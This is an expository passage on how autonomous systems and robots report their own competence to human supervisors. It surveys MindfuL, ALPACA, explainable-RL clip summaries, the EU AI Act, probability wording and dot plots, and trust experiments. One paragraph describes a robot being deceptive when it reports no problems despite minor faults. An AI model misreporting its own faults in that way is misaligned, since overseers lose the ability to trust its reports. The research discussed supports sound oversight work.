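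0.1 × ln(0.1/0.8) + 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.2) = 1.15

Identical proportions would give 0. When the difference is statistically significant, MindfuL alerts the operator that the situation is unfamiliar. It also describes the conditions, the system's strategy and its likely performance, and may recommend an action such as taking manual control.

Like a low surprise index, the alert can have more than one cause, and it doesn't show whether the task has become harder. Julia Filiberti, a scientist at BAE Systems, told Avionics International that MindfuL could identify degraded sensors, because corrupted data makes the surroundings look new. Fog and a dirty lens might therefore trigger the same alert.

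The topics come from statistics, so somebody has to decide what each one means in ordinary language. MindfuL has a second interface where users review past data and label the topics. If a user labels a topic "rain" when it actually corresponds to reflections from wet or polished surfaces, the forecast may still be accurate, but the operator will watch for the wrong thing.

Charles River Analytics took a different approach in its ALPACA project. The company's *Scientists Teach Artificial Intelligence Agents to Know Their Own Strengths* describes an experiment in MiniGrid, a simple grid world for testing AI agents. The researchers trained an agent on slippery floors, where it learned to keep well away from obstacles, and on normal floors, where it learned to take the shortest path. They then tried to recover these strategies from the agent's movements alone, and found that the recorded paths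 fell into clusters that matched the strategies.

ALPACA's next step is to build statements from causal models, which represent what produces a result, not just what tends to accompany it. Suppose the truck fails more often at night. Its cameras might be the cause, or more of the gang might be out after dark. The dispatcher can expect more failures at night either way, but the company needs to know the cause before it spends money on better cameras.

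### What the teams demonstrated

Much of what the two companies described was still a plan or came without results.

| System | Demonstrated | Planned, or described without results |
|---|---|---|
| MindfuL | Predictions of a neural network's performance and strategy from simulated road images | Convoys, satellite imagery, route planning and control of drone swarms |
| ALPACA | Recovery of an agent's strategies from its paths in a grid world | Tests in AirSim, a vehicle simulator, and on Jackal, an outdoor robot |

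The percentages that Planer and Sierchio reported for BAE Systems measure whether the monitor's predictions were right, but not whether an operator would understand a statement based on them.

UT Austin's *New DARPA Project on Competency-Aware Machine Learning* (2020) announced ALPACA research on how robots could assess their own perception in new surroundings and give people evidence for the assessment. Charles River Analytics' *ALPACA*, which describes a later stage of the project, includes a picture of the Jackal robot, captioned as using ALPACA to navigate a university campus, and calls the interface intuitive. It reports no success rates for the robot, no comparison of the robot's statements with its results, and no test with operators. DARPA has completed the programme, but that is not evidence that the statements were accurate or useful in the field.

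### Choosing examples from an agent's history

A company could show people what the agent does instead of reporting scores or conditions. Watching every run would take too long, so someone has to choose which moments to show. Sequeira and Gervasio (2019), in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, choose them using statistics that an agent gathers while it learns by trial and error.

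| Statistic | Moments it selects |
|---|---|
| How often the agent visits each state | Common and rare situations |
| How evenly it spreads its choices among the possible actions | Situations where it is sure or unsure what to do |
| The value of a state compared with the values of the states that can follow it | Favourable peaks and unfavourable low points |
| The probability of each move from one state to the next | The most likely route from a low point to a peak |

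For the second row, they use evenness. If the agent takes action *i* with probability pᵢ and has N possible actions, then

evenness = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ / ln N

The result is 0 if the agent always takes the same action and 1 if it takes every action equally often. The truck has five possible moves. At a junction where it turns left half the time and right half the time, its evenness is 0.43. If it turns left on 95 per cent of visits and right on the rest, its evenness falls to 0.12.

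The software then cuts a clip of about five seconds around each selected moment and adds a fade at each end, so viewers can see which part matters. If there are too many candidates, it keeps those that differ most from one another, for example in the game score at the time.

Sequeira and Gervasio tested these summaries with Frogger, a video game in which a frog has to cross a busy road and then a river by jumping between logs. They trained three agents. A well-tuned agent reached level 4.6 on average. A far-sighted agent, which saw cars from so far away that it hesitated, reached level 2.0. The third received such a large penalty for falling into the water that it never crossed the river or got past level 1.

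The researchers recruited 82 people online and analysed the answers of 77. Each participant saw six of eleven kinds of summary, with clips of all three agents side by side. The participants thought they were watching human players. They judged where each player spent its time, where it needed practice, whether it could reach advanced levels, and whether it needed help.

Clips of only unfavourable moments made people underrate the well-tuned agent and see too little difference between the three agents. Clips of only favourable moments didn't give a fully correct picture either. Summaries that paired common with rare situations did well overall, especially at showing where the well-tuned and far-sighted agents needed practice.

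The best clips also depended on what people were asked to judge. Sequeira and Gervasio compared people's relative ratings of the three agents with the agents' relative performance, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is the greatest difference. Clips of common situations scored 0.00 for judging who could reach advanced levels but 0.73 for judging who needed help. Clips of rare situations scored 0.92 for the first question and 0.03 for the second. A company that validated its video summaries with only one of these questions could therefore choose clips that mislead people about the other.

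A summary with one clip of each kind gave poor results overall, and people were least confident after watching it. They were most confident after watching a single sequence from a low point to a peak, which also gave them a reasonable idea of how the agents compared. However, the overall effect of summary type on confidence was not significant by the study's threshold.

No summary seemed to give people a correct view of the agent that avoided water. Sequeira and Gervasio report that viewers thought it needed practice everywhere, when its main difficulty was jumping onto the logs. But part of this result comes from how they measured the need for practice. They counted deaths in each region and left out lives lost by running out of moves. This agent never died in the river because it never jumped in, so a viewer who correctly chose the river would have been wrong by their measure.

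Selected clips also can't show how often something happens. Sequeira and Gervasio suggest adding figures for overall performance and a short description of what each clip illustrates. For the truck, a clip of a capture would be much more useful to a dispatcher if the report also stated that three runs in 100 end that way.

### A robot that answers questions

A designer could also let the supervisor ask for the information she needs. Frasca, Krause and colleagues (*Can You Do This?*, 2020) built this into DIARC, a software architecture for robots that converse. For each action, the robot stores the conditions that must hold before and during it, the expected result and a probability of success. If it has no probability for a task, it multiplies the probabilities of the task's steps.

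In a demonstration, the system ran on a Nao, a small humanoid robot. The instructor asked the robot whether it could dance, how it would do so and how likely it was to succeed. The robot listed seven movements and gave a 0.9 probability of success. The instructor later paused the dance to ask about the current, previous and next steps. After the dance, the robot gave its probability of success as 0.91667.

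A running average would produce that increase if the original 0.9 counted as five earlier attempts: (0.9 × 5 + 1)/6 = 0.91667. The instructor could not tell from either answer how much experience it was based on. The problem is worse for new tasks. The robot assumes a probability of 0.5 for any basic movement it has never tried. For a new dance of seven such movements, it would calculate 0.5⁷ and report a chance of success below 1 per cent. An instructor would take this for a confident prediction of failure, although it reflects only a lack of data.

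The probability also doesn't account for the surroundings, so it is the same in an open room and a cluttered one. Partway through a task, it still includes the steps the robot has already completed. Frasca and colleagues say the software could be extended to count only the remaining steps, and suggest simulating an action in new surroundings to estimate its chance of success there. *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* warns that without current estimates, a person may push the robot beyond its abilities.

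The demonstration shows that a robot can retrieve such information on request, but not that people ask the right questions. A dispatcher who has never heard of the gang's new habits would have no reason to ask about them, so the software should give serious warnings without being asked and provide the rest on request.

### Deciding now and finding the fault

*Metrics for Robot Proficiency Self-assessment and Communication of Proficiency in Human-robot Teams* (Norton, Admoni and colleagues, 2022) lists the kinds of information that a competency report can contain. Besides the probability of success, a robot can report how new the task is, which objects or surroundings affect it, which internal rule limits what the robot may do, how a failure would affect later work, and which alternatives are more likely to succeed. In one example, a robot that collects parts for a person building gearboxes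 explains that it has a better chance of putting the bolts in the red bin than in the green one because the red bin is closer.

An alternative of this kind is especially useful to a supervisor because she can act on it. For the truck, the alternative might be to leave at six in the morning to avoid the fog. She can accept that suggestion without knowing why the cameras do badly in fog.

An engineer has more time and needs different information: the log, the failed prediction and the planner's settings, including on runs that succeeded. *IxDRL* (Sequeira and Gervasio, 2023) extends the pair's earlier work to agents built on deep neural networks, and engineers are one of its intended audiences. The toolkit scores every step of a run on measures such as the agent's confidence in its action and the gap between actual and predicted reward. It then groups similar runs to find the conditions behind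 different patterns of behaviour, and estimates which elements of the task contributed most to an unusual score. Sequeira and Gervasio tested it on a simulated hopping robot, the arcade game Breakout and a combat task in StarCraft II.

Such detail would slow a dispatcher down. Norton and colleagues propose measuring a report's comprehensiveness as the number of kinds of information it contains, divided by the number the robot could communicate. They also note that fuller communication may be less efficient. Designers should not treat a high ratio as a goal in itself, because people were poor at judging the Frogger agents from the summary that included everything. Norton and colleagues describe their measures as a starting point, and researchers have yet to validate some of them.

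A short report can be deceptive. Norton and colleagues consider a robot deceptive if it reports no problems when it has minor faults that are unlikely to affect the task. A designer could avoid this by having the robot tell the dispatcher that no known fault is likely to affect the delivery, and send the engineer the full list of faults. Both reports would be true and suited to the decisions their readers have to make.

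### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, specifies part of what a report must contain for "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applications or assesses people's credit. Article 13 requires the provider of such a system to give instructions to the deployer, the organisation that uses it. The instructions must include the system's intended purpose, the accuracy to expect, any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy, and foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. Where appropriate, they must also explain how well the system performs for particular groups of people and how to interpret its output.

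Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that the people who oversee it while it runs can understand its capacities and limitations, notice anomalies, interpret its output correctly, override or disregard that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. The Act applies these requirements as far as they are appropriate and proportionate.

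Neither Article 13 nor Article 14 requires a confidence score for each task. The instructions under Article 13 most resemble a statement of conditions, which the provider writes in advance for the whole system. A warning such as "untested in fog" belongs there, but it won't alert an overseer when fog arrives. Article 14 gives providers a reason to supply live information as well, such as a competency report, because an overseer can't respond to an anomaly she has no way to notice.

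The two articles don't apply directly to the doughnut truck, because road vehicles, like civil drones, come under separate EU safety rules. The Act also exempts systems used only for military purposes.

The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment to the EU AI Act, the Digital Omnibus, had entered into force and postponed providers' duties for high-risk systems. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including recruitment and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices.

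## Numbers, words and graphics

A dispatcher who sees "Confidence: 0.33" on her screen will probably take it for a one-in-three chance of success and cancel the run. But if the number is an outcome score at order 1, the chance of success could be 95 per cent or 5 per cent, since the reliable agent and the gambler both scored 0.33. Either way the score is favourable, so cancelling gives up an expected gain. The software has made no error, but the second premise of the case for competency reports fails because she has not read the report as its designers meant it.

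### Turning scores into words

Designers can replace the misleading decimal with a word. In *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, a simulated robot ran each task 100 times in advance, computed its outcome score and displayed a sentence such as "The green robot has good confidence in navigating to the goal", with the adjective taken from a five-level scale. The last column of the table below gives the average excess divided by the average shortfall, for *k* = 1.

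| Outcome score | Word | Meaning that operators learned | Excess ÷ shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to −0.75 | very bad | Will fall far short of expectations | Below 0.14 |
| −0.75 to −0.25 | bad | Will fall short | 0.14 to 0.6 |
| −0.25 to 0.25 | fair | Equal chance of exceeding or falling short | 0.6 to 1.67 |
| 0.25 to 0.75 | good | Will exceed expectations | 1.67 to 7 |
| 0.75 to 1 | very good | Will greatly exceed them | Above 7 |

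The printed scale puts 0.25 and 0.75 in two levels each, so a programmer has to decide which word they get. More seriously, a score of 0.24 is "fair" and 0.26 is "good", although the two runs are almost equally promising. Scores of 0.26 and 0.74 are both "good", although the average excess is 1.7 times the average shortfall at 0.26 and 6.7 times at 0.74. The score even changed sign, from −0.16 to +0.12, when the dispatcher relaxed the truck's limit from ten steps to twelve, but the report would have stayed at "fair".

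The word also depends on the steepness constant *k*. If the average excess is 1.5 times the average shortfall, the score is 0.20 ("fair") with *k* = 1 and 0.38 ("good") with *k* = 2. Two engineers who chose these different values would get different words for the truck from identical simulations.

The explanation of "fair" would suit an order 0 score, but the robot's score also depended on the size of each gain and loss. An agent with a 95 per cent chance of gaining 1 point and a 5 per cent chance of losing 19 would score zero, and an operator who had learned the scale perfectly would think it was as likely to lose points as to gain them.

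The sentence also left out the standard, which was a total of zero points. The robot lost 1 point for each move and gained 100 for reaching the goal. A robot that was certain to arrive, but only after 120 moves, would total −20 points, so its confidence score would be −1 and it would report "very bad confidence in navigating to the goal". "Very unlikely to reach the goal within 100 moves" would have been true and no harder to read.

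### A percentage of what?

The agent could report the chance of success instead, but percentages are ambiguous too. If the truck has a "70 per cent chance of success", the dispatcher may think that it succeeds on 70 per cent of runs like this one, that 70 per cent of the doughnuts will arrive, or that the truck will get 70 per cent of the way. She needs to know the reference class, which is the set of events that the percentage refers to.

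Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005), in *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, asked 750 people in five cities what that forecast meant. Meteorologists mean that when conditions are like today's, it rains the next day in 3 cases out of 10. Participants chose between this meaning, rain for 30 per cent of the time, and rain in 30 per cent of the region. About two-thirds of New Yorkers chose the meteorologists' meaning, but only a fifth to a third of people in Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin and Milan did. The most common answer in all four European cities was rain for 30 per cent of the time. A few people gave other meanings, such as that 3 out of 10 meteorologists expected rain.

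Familiarity helped only a little. Forecasters in the Netherlands had given the public chances of rain since 1975, yet most respondents in Amsterdam chose a wrong meaning. Across the whole sample, the share of a person's life spent with such forecasts correlated only weakly (0.2) with choosing the right meaning. A company should not assume that its dispatchers will learn what a percentage means by seeing it every day.

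Misreading the forecast had little effect on what people planned to do. On average, those who understood it would take an umbrella when the chance of rain reached 56 per cent, compared with 54 per cent for those who took the figure as a share of the time and 51 per cent for those who took it as a share of the region. A dispatcher's mistake could matter more. If she takes a 70 per cent chance of success to mean that 70 per cent of the doughnuts will arrive, she may promise a customer a partial order when there is a 3-in-10 chance that the whole delivery fails.

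A frequency such as "7 of 10 runs like this one" includes the class of events it refers to. Gigerenzer and colleagues describe a psychiatrist who used to warn patients that Prozac gave them a 30 to 50 per cent chance of a sexual problem. Many patients took this to mean that something would go wrong in 30 to 50 per cent of their sexual encounters. When he told them instead that three to five of every ten patients have such a problem, they seemed less anxious.

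The story is only an anecdote, and the rain survey did not test whether frequencies improve understanding. Its correct answer, a share of days, was the one Europeans most often picked as the least appropriate. The evidence for frequencies is better in other tasks. In *When (ish) is My Bus*, Kay, Kola and colleagues cite experiments in which people reasoned more accurately about medical tests and similar problems when they saw counts instead of percentages. But those problems required people to combine several probabilities, while a dispatcher may only have to read one.

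"Runs like this one" can also mislead, because the agent's frequencies usually come from simulation and a dispatcher could easily mistake them for a record of real deliveries. "In 7 of 10 simulated deliveries on this map" avoids that. If the figures do come from real deliveries, raw counts are more informative than a rounded "3 in 4" because they show how much data is behind the rate. Nine successes in 12 night runs and 300 in 400 day runs are both 75 per cent, but the long-run success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 43 to 95 per cent at night, compared with roughly 70 to 80 per cent by day.

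### Words for probabilities

Most people prefer to describe uncertainty in words rather than numbers, because words feel more natural and exact figures can suggest false precision, according to *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016). The IPCC, the United Nations' climate panel, therefore uses a fixed list of terms and publishes a table of their meanings.

Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, tested whether readers understand these terms. They gave 223 volunteers 13 sentences based on the panel's 2007 report and asked what probability the authors had in mind. One group saw only the sentences, and another could also open the panel's table at any time. Two more groups saw a numerical range next to each term, either the panel's own or a narrower one. The table below compares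 the two groups that saw numbers in the text with the two that did not.

| Term | Panel's meaning | Median estimate, word alone | Median estimate, word and range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Above 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 33% | 17% |

When the text gave no numbers, the median estimate was the same for "unlikely" and "very unlikely". A quarter of participants put "very likely" below 70 per cent. Printing the ranges reduced the share of estimates outside the panel's limits from 53 to 41 per cent. That is a worthwhile improvement, but many estimates were still outside the limits even though the correct range was usually printed a few words away.

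Giving readers a separate table helped less. Readers gave the lowest and highest probabilities that a term could mean, and only 6 per cent of their ranges fell wholly within the panel's when they had no table, compared with 14 per cent when they had one. A key in the dispatcher's manual explaining the colours or words would probably help about as little.

Some of the trouble with the negative terms may come from the test sentences. To use each term equally often, the researchers reworded four sentences, and three of the six with "unlikely" or "very unlikely" ended up with a double negative. In one, it was "very unlikely" that heat waves would not become more frequent. People could misread such a sentence even if they understood "very unlikely".

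A much larger study, which Budescu summarizes, had the same main result. Almost 11,000 people, answering in 17 languages, read eight of the panel's sentences. In every sample, they took the terms to mean probabilities closer to 50 per cent than the panel intended, and ranges beside the words brought their readings closer to the panel's. The ranges also made people's readings more alike across languages, which would matter to a company with trucks in several countries.

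Cut-offs can be wrong too. Budescu and others asked Americans what the panel's terms meant in everyday use and chose new cut-offs to fit the answers. About 40 per cent of British and Australian readings agreed with the new cut-offs, compared with 26 per cent for the panel's own. The robot's scale has cut-offs at ±0.25 and ±0.75, but operators may mean something else by "good". A designer could ask a sample of dispatchers what chance of success they attach to each word and set the cut-offs from their answers.

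A number beside the word helps only if the reader understands it, as in "likely (about 7 in 10)". "Good (0.33)" would repeat the original mistake. A range can also show how precise the forecast is. In the 2009 experiment, readers who saw narrower ranges gave narrower ranges themselves. Their ranges for "very likely" were 11 percentage points wide instead of 23. The software could therefore report "60 to 80 per cent" for a well-tested road and a much wider range for one it has hardly driven.

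### Counting dots

A graphic can show the whole spread of possible results. In 2016 Kay and colleagues introduced the quantile dot plot, designed for phone screens. The software sorts the possible results, divides them into equally probable groups and draws one dot for each group. With 20 dots, each dot stands for a 5 per cent chance.

Suppose the truck has 50 minutes to deliver, and its software has simulated the run 1,000 times. It sorts the results and plots the 25th, the 75th, the 125th and so on. (Drawing 20 runs at random would give a different picture each time.) Captures have no arrival time, so they need a row of their own. Turned on its side, the plot might look like this:

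| Result | Each dot is 1 run in 20 |
|---|---|
| Arrives after 20 minutes | ●● |
| Arrives after 25 minutes | ●●● |
| Arrives after 30 minutes | ●●●● |
| Arrives after 35 minutes | ●●● |
| Arrives after 40 minutes | ●● |
| Arrives after 55 minutes, 5 minutes late | ●●●● |
| Caught by the gang | ●● |

The dispatcher can count 14 of 20 dots that show an arrival within the 50-minute deadline. If the customer phones to ask for the doughnuts within 35 minutes, the dispatcher can count again and get 12. She couldn't work out the chance of meeting the new deadline from a single percentage for the old one.

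Kay and colleagues asked 541 people, most of them users of a bus-arrival app, to read probabilities from four displays: 20 dots, 100 dots, a row of stripes, and a smooth curve in which area represents probability. Estimates from 20 dots had a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points and were only about 1.15 times as precise as estimates from the curve. Estimates from 100 dots were no more precise than those from the curve, perhaps because people stopped counting and judged the area instead. People were also more confident with 20 dots, and more confident people tended to make slightly smaller errors.

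A more precise reading doesn't guarantee a better decision. *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making* (Fernandes, Walls and colleagues, 2018) tested decisions directly, with 408 people who were paid according to how well they chose. In each of 40 rounds, participants saw a bus forecast and decided when to go to the stop. They gained coins for time spent on something enjoyable and lost coins for time spent waiting. After each round they found out whether they had caught the bus. The researchers compared each choice's expected earnings with those of the best possible choice.

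People who saw a 50-dot plot reached 97 per cent of the best possible earnings, compared with about 92 per cent for people who saw only a predicted arrival time. The 95 per cent interval for this difference was 2 to 8 percentage points. People who saw the plot also made more consistent decisions. The standard deviation of each person's results was about 3 points, which was 4 points lower than with the predicted time alone.

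A cumulative curve, which shows the chance of still catching the bus at each moment, did nearly as well, although earlier researchers had thought such curves too difficult for the public. Sentences saying that the bus had a 60 or 99 per cent chance of arriving after a given time worked nearly as well as 20 dots, but sentences using 85 per cent were little better than no information about uncertainty. Fernandes and colleagues suggest that one sentence gives people only one point on the distribution, which they can't adapt when the consequences of missing the bus change.

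### Bars, gauges and error bars

Simpler graphics have some of the same problems as numbers and words. If a designer draws the outcome score as a bar from −1 to +1, a score of 0.33 fills two-thirds of it. The dispatcher then sees "0.33" next to a bar that looks like 67 per cent, and at order 1 neither figure is the chance of success. A gauge with red, amber and green zones has cut-offs, so it loses the same information as a five-word scale. A dial can show a probability accurately and still leave out the reference class. Gigerenzer and colleagues found that one Berlin newspaper printed its chance of rain on a dial every day but never explained what the figure meant.

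Error bars show a range, but Kay and colleagues point out that the same bar can stand for a standard deviation, a standard error or a 95 per cent interval, and many people don't understand any of these. Readers may also treat the bar as an optional addition to the main estimate and ignore it. In the paid bus experiment, displays of the 50 and 95 per cent intervals led to worse decisions than dot plots. For the truck, an interval of arrival times also leaves out the runs on which the gang catches it.

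Neither bus experiment included a gauge, so the case against gauges rests on what they leave out, not on a measured loss.

### Sets of possible answers

The dispatcher may ask a question with several possible answers, such as which junction the gang is watching tonight. A conformal prediction set lists enough of those answers to include the true one in a chosen share of cases, say 90 per cent.

Suppose engineers have records of 99 nights on which they later learned where the gang had been. For each night, they look up the probability the software gave to the true junction. They use the tenth lowest of these probabilities, say 0.20, as a cut-off, and from then on the software lists every junction to which it gives at least 0.20. If tonight is like the recorded nights, then when the probability of tonight's true junction is ranked with the other 99, it is equally likely to have any of the 100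 ranks, so the list omits that junction at most 10 per cent of the time.

If the software gives the bridge a probability of 0.55, the market 0.25, the station 0.15 and the depot 0.05, the set is the bridge and the market. On a harder night, with probabilities of 0.30, 0.26, 0.23 and 0.21, the set contains all four places. The length of the list shows how uncertain the software is, so the dispatcher doesn't have to interpret decimals. The guarantee holds even if the software's probabilities are badly calibrated.

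However, the guarantee fails if the gang changes its habits, because tonight is then unlike the recorded nights. The 90 per cent is also an average over all nights. A list of all four junctions is always right. If the software produces that list on 20 per cent of nights, the shorter lists could be right only 87.5 per cent of the time and the overall rate would still be 90 per cent. The dispatcher may also think that the gang has a 90 per cent chance of being at each listed junction. The wording "On 9 of 10 nights, the gang is at one of the junctions listed" would make it clear to her that the reference class is nights.

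Prediction sets are less useful for the decision to approve or cancel. The only possible answers are success and failure, and she learns less from a set that contains both than from "14 in 20". For arrival times, a similar method produces an interval with a guaranteed hit rate, but captures need a separate figure.

### Advice borrowed from weather and transport

Most of this advice comes from studies of rain, climate and buses, and it may not fully apply to machines that report on themselves. Readers in the climate study made no decisions. In the paid bus experiment, the researchers drew each bus's arrival from the same distribution that people saw, so the forecasts were correct by design. A truck's model may be wrong, and a clear picture of a wrong forecast could mislead a dispatcher more than a vague one. The bus passengers also practised 40 times with immediate feedback, and those with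 the better displays made better decisions as they practised, whereas a dispatcher gets no such feedback on the runs she cancels.

*Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* provides more direct evidence. Its 155 participants could let the robot drive or steer it themselves, and the researchers compared the robot's share of the moves under each of the five words. Participants let the robot drive significantly more when it reported "fair", "good" or "very good" confidence than when it reported "bad" or "very bad". The study reports no significant differences among the words within either group, so the five words worked more like two levels of confidence. The participants had also read a description of each word and taken a quiz, which supervisors in a busy control room might not do.

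That experiment compared the robot's words with random words and with no report. It didn't compare words with percentages, frequencies or dots, so it can't show which format best conveys machine confidence. To compare the formats directly, researchers could show operators reports on the same simulated runs in each format and ask for their own estimate of the robot's chance of success before they decide. Researchers could then distinguish reports that people misread from reports that they understood but ignored.

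### The same assessment, badly and well reported

The author wrote the two reports below as illustrations, and their wording is untested. Both describe the 20 dots above. Suppose each step takes the truck five minutes and the gang catches it after two steps. The runs that arrive on time then beat the break-even standard by 400 points on average, while late runs miss it by 100 and those that end in capture by 1,200. The UPM is 0.7 × 400 = 280 and the LPM is 0.2 × 100 + 0.1 × 1,200 = 140, so the outcome score is 140/420, or 0.33.

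A bad report:

> Confidence: 0.33 (good). The truck should succeed.

A better one:

> This delivery is likely to arrive on time (14 in 20). We simulated it on tonight's map. Out of every 20 runs, 14 arrive within 50 minutes, 4 arrive about 5 minutes late, and the gang catches the truck in 2. Of the last 60 real deliveries with a similar forecast, 41 arrived on time.

A dispatcher who believes the "0.33" in the bad report will cancel and give up an average gain of 140 points. One who believes "good" will approve without knowing that the truck gets caught in 2 of 20 runs. Neither can tell whether a late delivery counts as success.

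The better report puts a count beside "likely" and gives both risks, lateness and capture, out of 20, so the dispatcher can compare them without doing arithmetic. A separate line about real deliveries lets her check the forecast against the record. The report takes longer to read, so a dispatcher with 30 trucks to approve might see only its first line and open the rest, including the dot plot, when a run looks doubtful. If the model fitted badly, a warning about the poor fit would replace the first line.

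## Whether reports improve supervisors' decisions

The third and fourth premises of the case for competency reports are that people change how much they rely on the machine and that the result they achieve together improves. The third fails if a dispatcher understands "14 in 20" as its designers meant it but still approves every run out of habit. The fourth fails if she cancels all the doubtful runs and loses more in missed deliveries than she saves by keeping trucks from being captured.

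### Measuring trust, reliance and results

Researchers check whether people understand a report by giving them a quiz or asking them to estimate the machine's chance of success. *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* measured trust by asking people to rate a robot's reliability and capability after each group of tasks.

For reliance, researchers can count approvals if the only choice is to approve or cancel. When a person and a robot can take turns at the controls, the same study uses the control proportion:

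control proportion = (robot's moves − person's moves) / (robot's moves + person's moves)

The control proportion is +1 if the robot makes every move and −1 if the person does. If the robot makes 24 moves and the person makes 6, it is 0.6. It doesn't show whether the robot should have been driving, so researchers need to compare it across easy and hard tasks. It also rises when the robot wastes moves. If the robot wanders and takes 44 moves over the same stretch, the control proportion rises to 0.76, although the person has relied on the robot no more than before.

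Joint performance is the result the person and the machine achieve together, such as the number of successful deliveries minus a penalty for captures.

These measures can change independently. A questionnaire gives one rating for a whole group of tasks, while a supervisor decides about each task separately. A good report should lead her to rely on the robot more for easy maps and less for hard ones. Her average trust might then stay the same, even though many of her decisions improve. Reliance also depends on more than trust. Williams, Yuh and Jain, engineers at Purdue University, model it as a function of people's trust in the system and their confidence in their own ability at the task. For example, expert drivers who trust a robot may still prefer to steer because they are confident in their own driving.

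What a study can show about confidence reports depends on its comparison group as much as on its measures. In a classification experiment in *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and HHAI Performance* (Tejeda Lemus et al.), one group saw only the AI's top choice, always in the same shade of green. The other group saw all the AI's predictions, with darker shades for higher confidence. This second group therefore learned the AI's second and third choices as well as its confidence, and either could affect how people decide.

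### Approving or cancelling a delivery

Brett Israelsen's 2019 doctoral thesis tested competency reports using the doughnut truck. He recruited 255 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. They saw randomly generated road maps in which the goal and the starting points of the truck and the gang varied. For each map, they could only approve the delivery or cancel it. The truck planned with a tree search, so a run could go badly because the map was hard or because the plan was poor.

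Each person in the experiment saw only one kind of display (a between-subjects design). People received a report on the likely outcome, a report on the planner, both, or neither. The software converted each score to a point on a simple rating scale.

In *Toward Transparent Communication of Machine Self-Confidence for Uncertain Decision-Making* (McGinley and Ahmed, 2020), a supervisor gained 1 point for approving a run that succeeded, lost 1 for approving one that ended in capture, and lost 0.25 for cancelling. Approving a run with a chance of success *p* earns 2*p* − 1 points on average, so approving is better than cancelling whenever *p* is above 0.375. For example, approving a run with a 45 per cent chance of success loses 0.1 points on average, which is less than the 0.25 lost by cancelling.

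Suppose that 15 of 30 runs have an 80 per cent chance of success and the other 15 have a 20 per cent chance. Under this rule, a supervisor who can't tell them apart scores 0 points in total, on average, if she approves everything and −7.5 if she cancels everything. If a report lets her approve only the easy runs and cancel the rest, she averages 15 × 0.6 − 15 × 0.25 = 5.25 points.

Israelsen and colleagues write that the people in the experiment who received both reports performed significantly better than the other groups but trusted the software only slightly more. In McGinley and Ahmed's slightly different account, either report, or both together, had a strong positive effect on the score, a weaker effect on trust and a negligible effect on decision time. The researchers had expected reports to speed up decisions, but reading them made people neither faster nor noticeably slower.

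The published summaries disagree on some details, such as the number of decisions each person made, which McGinley and Ahmed give as 30 and Israelsen and Ahmed give as 40. Israelsen and colleagues explain "better" as completing more deliveries, which is a poor measure on its own. In the invented example, the supervisor who approves everything completes 15 deliveries on average and scores 0, while the careful one completes 12 and scores 5.25. The effect on the score is much better evidence that people chose the right runs. None of the three summaries states how many points the reports added, so a company could not use the summaries to estimate its own gain.

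Israelsen and colleagues interpret the small rise in trust as a good sign. The deliveries were difficult, so a large rise would have suggested that the mere presence of a report impressed people. This is reasonable, but average trust would also barely change if the reports had little effect on what people believed about the truck. Asking people to estimate the truck's chances of success on each map would distinguish between these explanations.

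The comparison group in this experiment saw no report, so the result can't show whether people benefited from the information in the reports or paid more attention because they had something to read.

### Steering a robot past craters

In *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed gave participants more control by letting them take over the steering or hand it back at any point. The simulated robot had to cross a grid about 30 squares wide. The map showed obstacles only near the robot or in places it had already explored. Hitting a crater ended the task. Debris knocked the robot off course only when it was driving itself, so a person who took over near debris had an advantage over the robot.

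Participants began each task with 5 bonus points. They lost all 5 if the robot fell into a crater, 3 if they gave up, and 0.1 for each move they made by hand. Steering the whole way lost them about 3 points, the same as giving up. If a person can always reach the goal by hand, she keeps 2 points that way, so she should steer from the start only if the robot's chance of success is below 40 per cent. She can often do better by letting the robot cross open ground and taking over near a hazard.

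The researchers randomly gave participants either reports computed from simulations or reports chosen at random from the same five phrases. They also assigned each person a robot that drove well or one that made a random move half the time. Every participant did some tasks without a report.

Participants had significantly fewer failures with computed reports than with no reports. The paper reports a moderate effect, with a Cramér's V of 0.22 on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1. However, its test statistic of 19.8 over 904 tasks gives a V of about 0.15, which is usually considered small.

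Participants also abandoned tasks more often when they had a report. The significance test covered successes, failures and abandoned tasks together, so it doesn't show how much of the fall in failures came from extra successes. This matters because an abandoned task saves only 2 points compared with a failure, while a success that the robot achieves alone saves 5. The test also treated every task as independent, although each person did several, which probably makes the result look more certain than it is.

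Reports had little effect on stated trust. Ratings of capability and reliability were slightly higher with computed reports, but neither difference was significant (p = 0.06 and p = 0.25). The robot's driving had a much larger effect, with people rating the good driver at least one standard deviation above the erratic one on both scales. The researchers suggest that the questionnaire asked about performance, and that people may have judged the robot's driving without considering how well it assessed itself.

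Two details make it hard to know how accurate the computed reports were. The formula printed in the paper can't produce both favourable and unfavourable scores, so the robot must have used a somewhat different one. The paper also describes only one set of simulations for each map, run with the robot's normal policy. If the erratic robots displayed the same reports, those reports were too optimistic, and the experiment may understate the benefit of accurate reports.

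### What random reports can rule out

Random reports serve as a placebo. A random sentence above the map should remind people to be careful just as well as a computed one, so if people do better with computed reports, the information in those reports must be responsible.

Random reports also separate the effect of the report from the effect of the map. An accurate robot reports "bad confidence" on difficult maps, where a person can often see the craters for herself. If she takes the controls, she may be responding to the craters rather than the report. A random report is unrelated to the map's difficulty, so any change in how people steer must come from the report.

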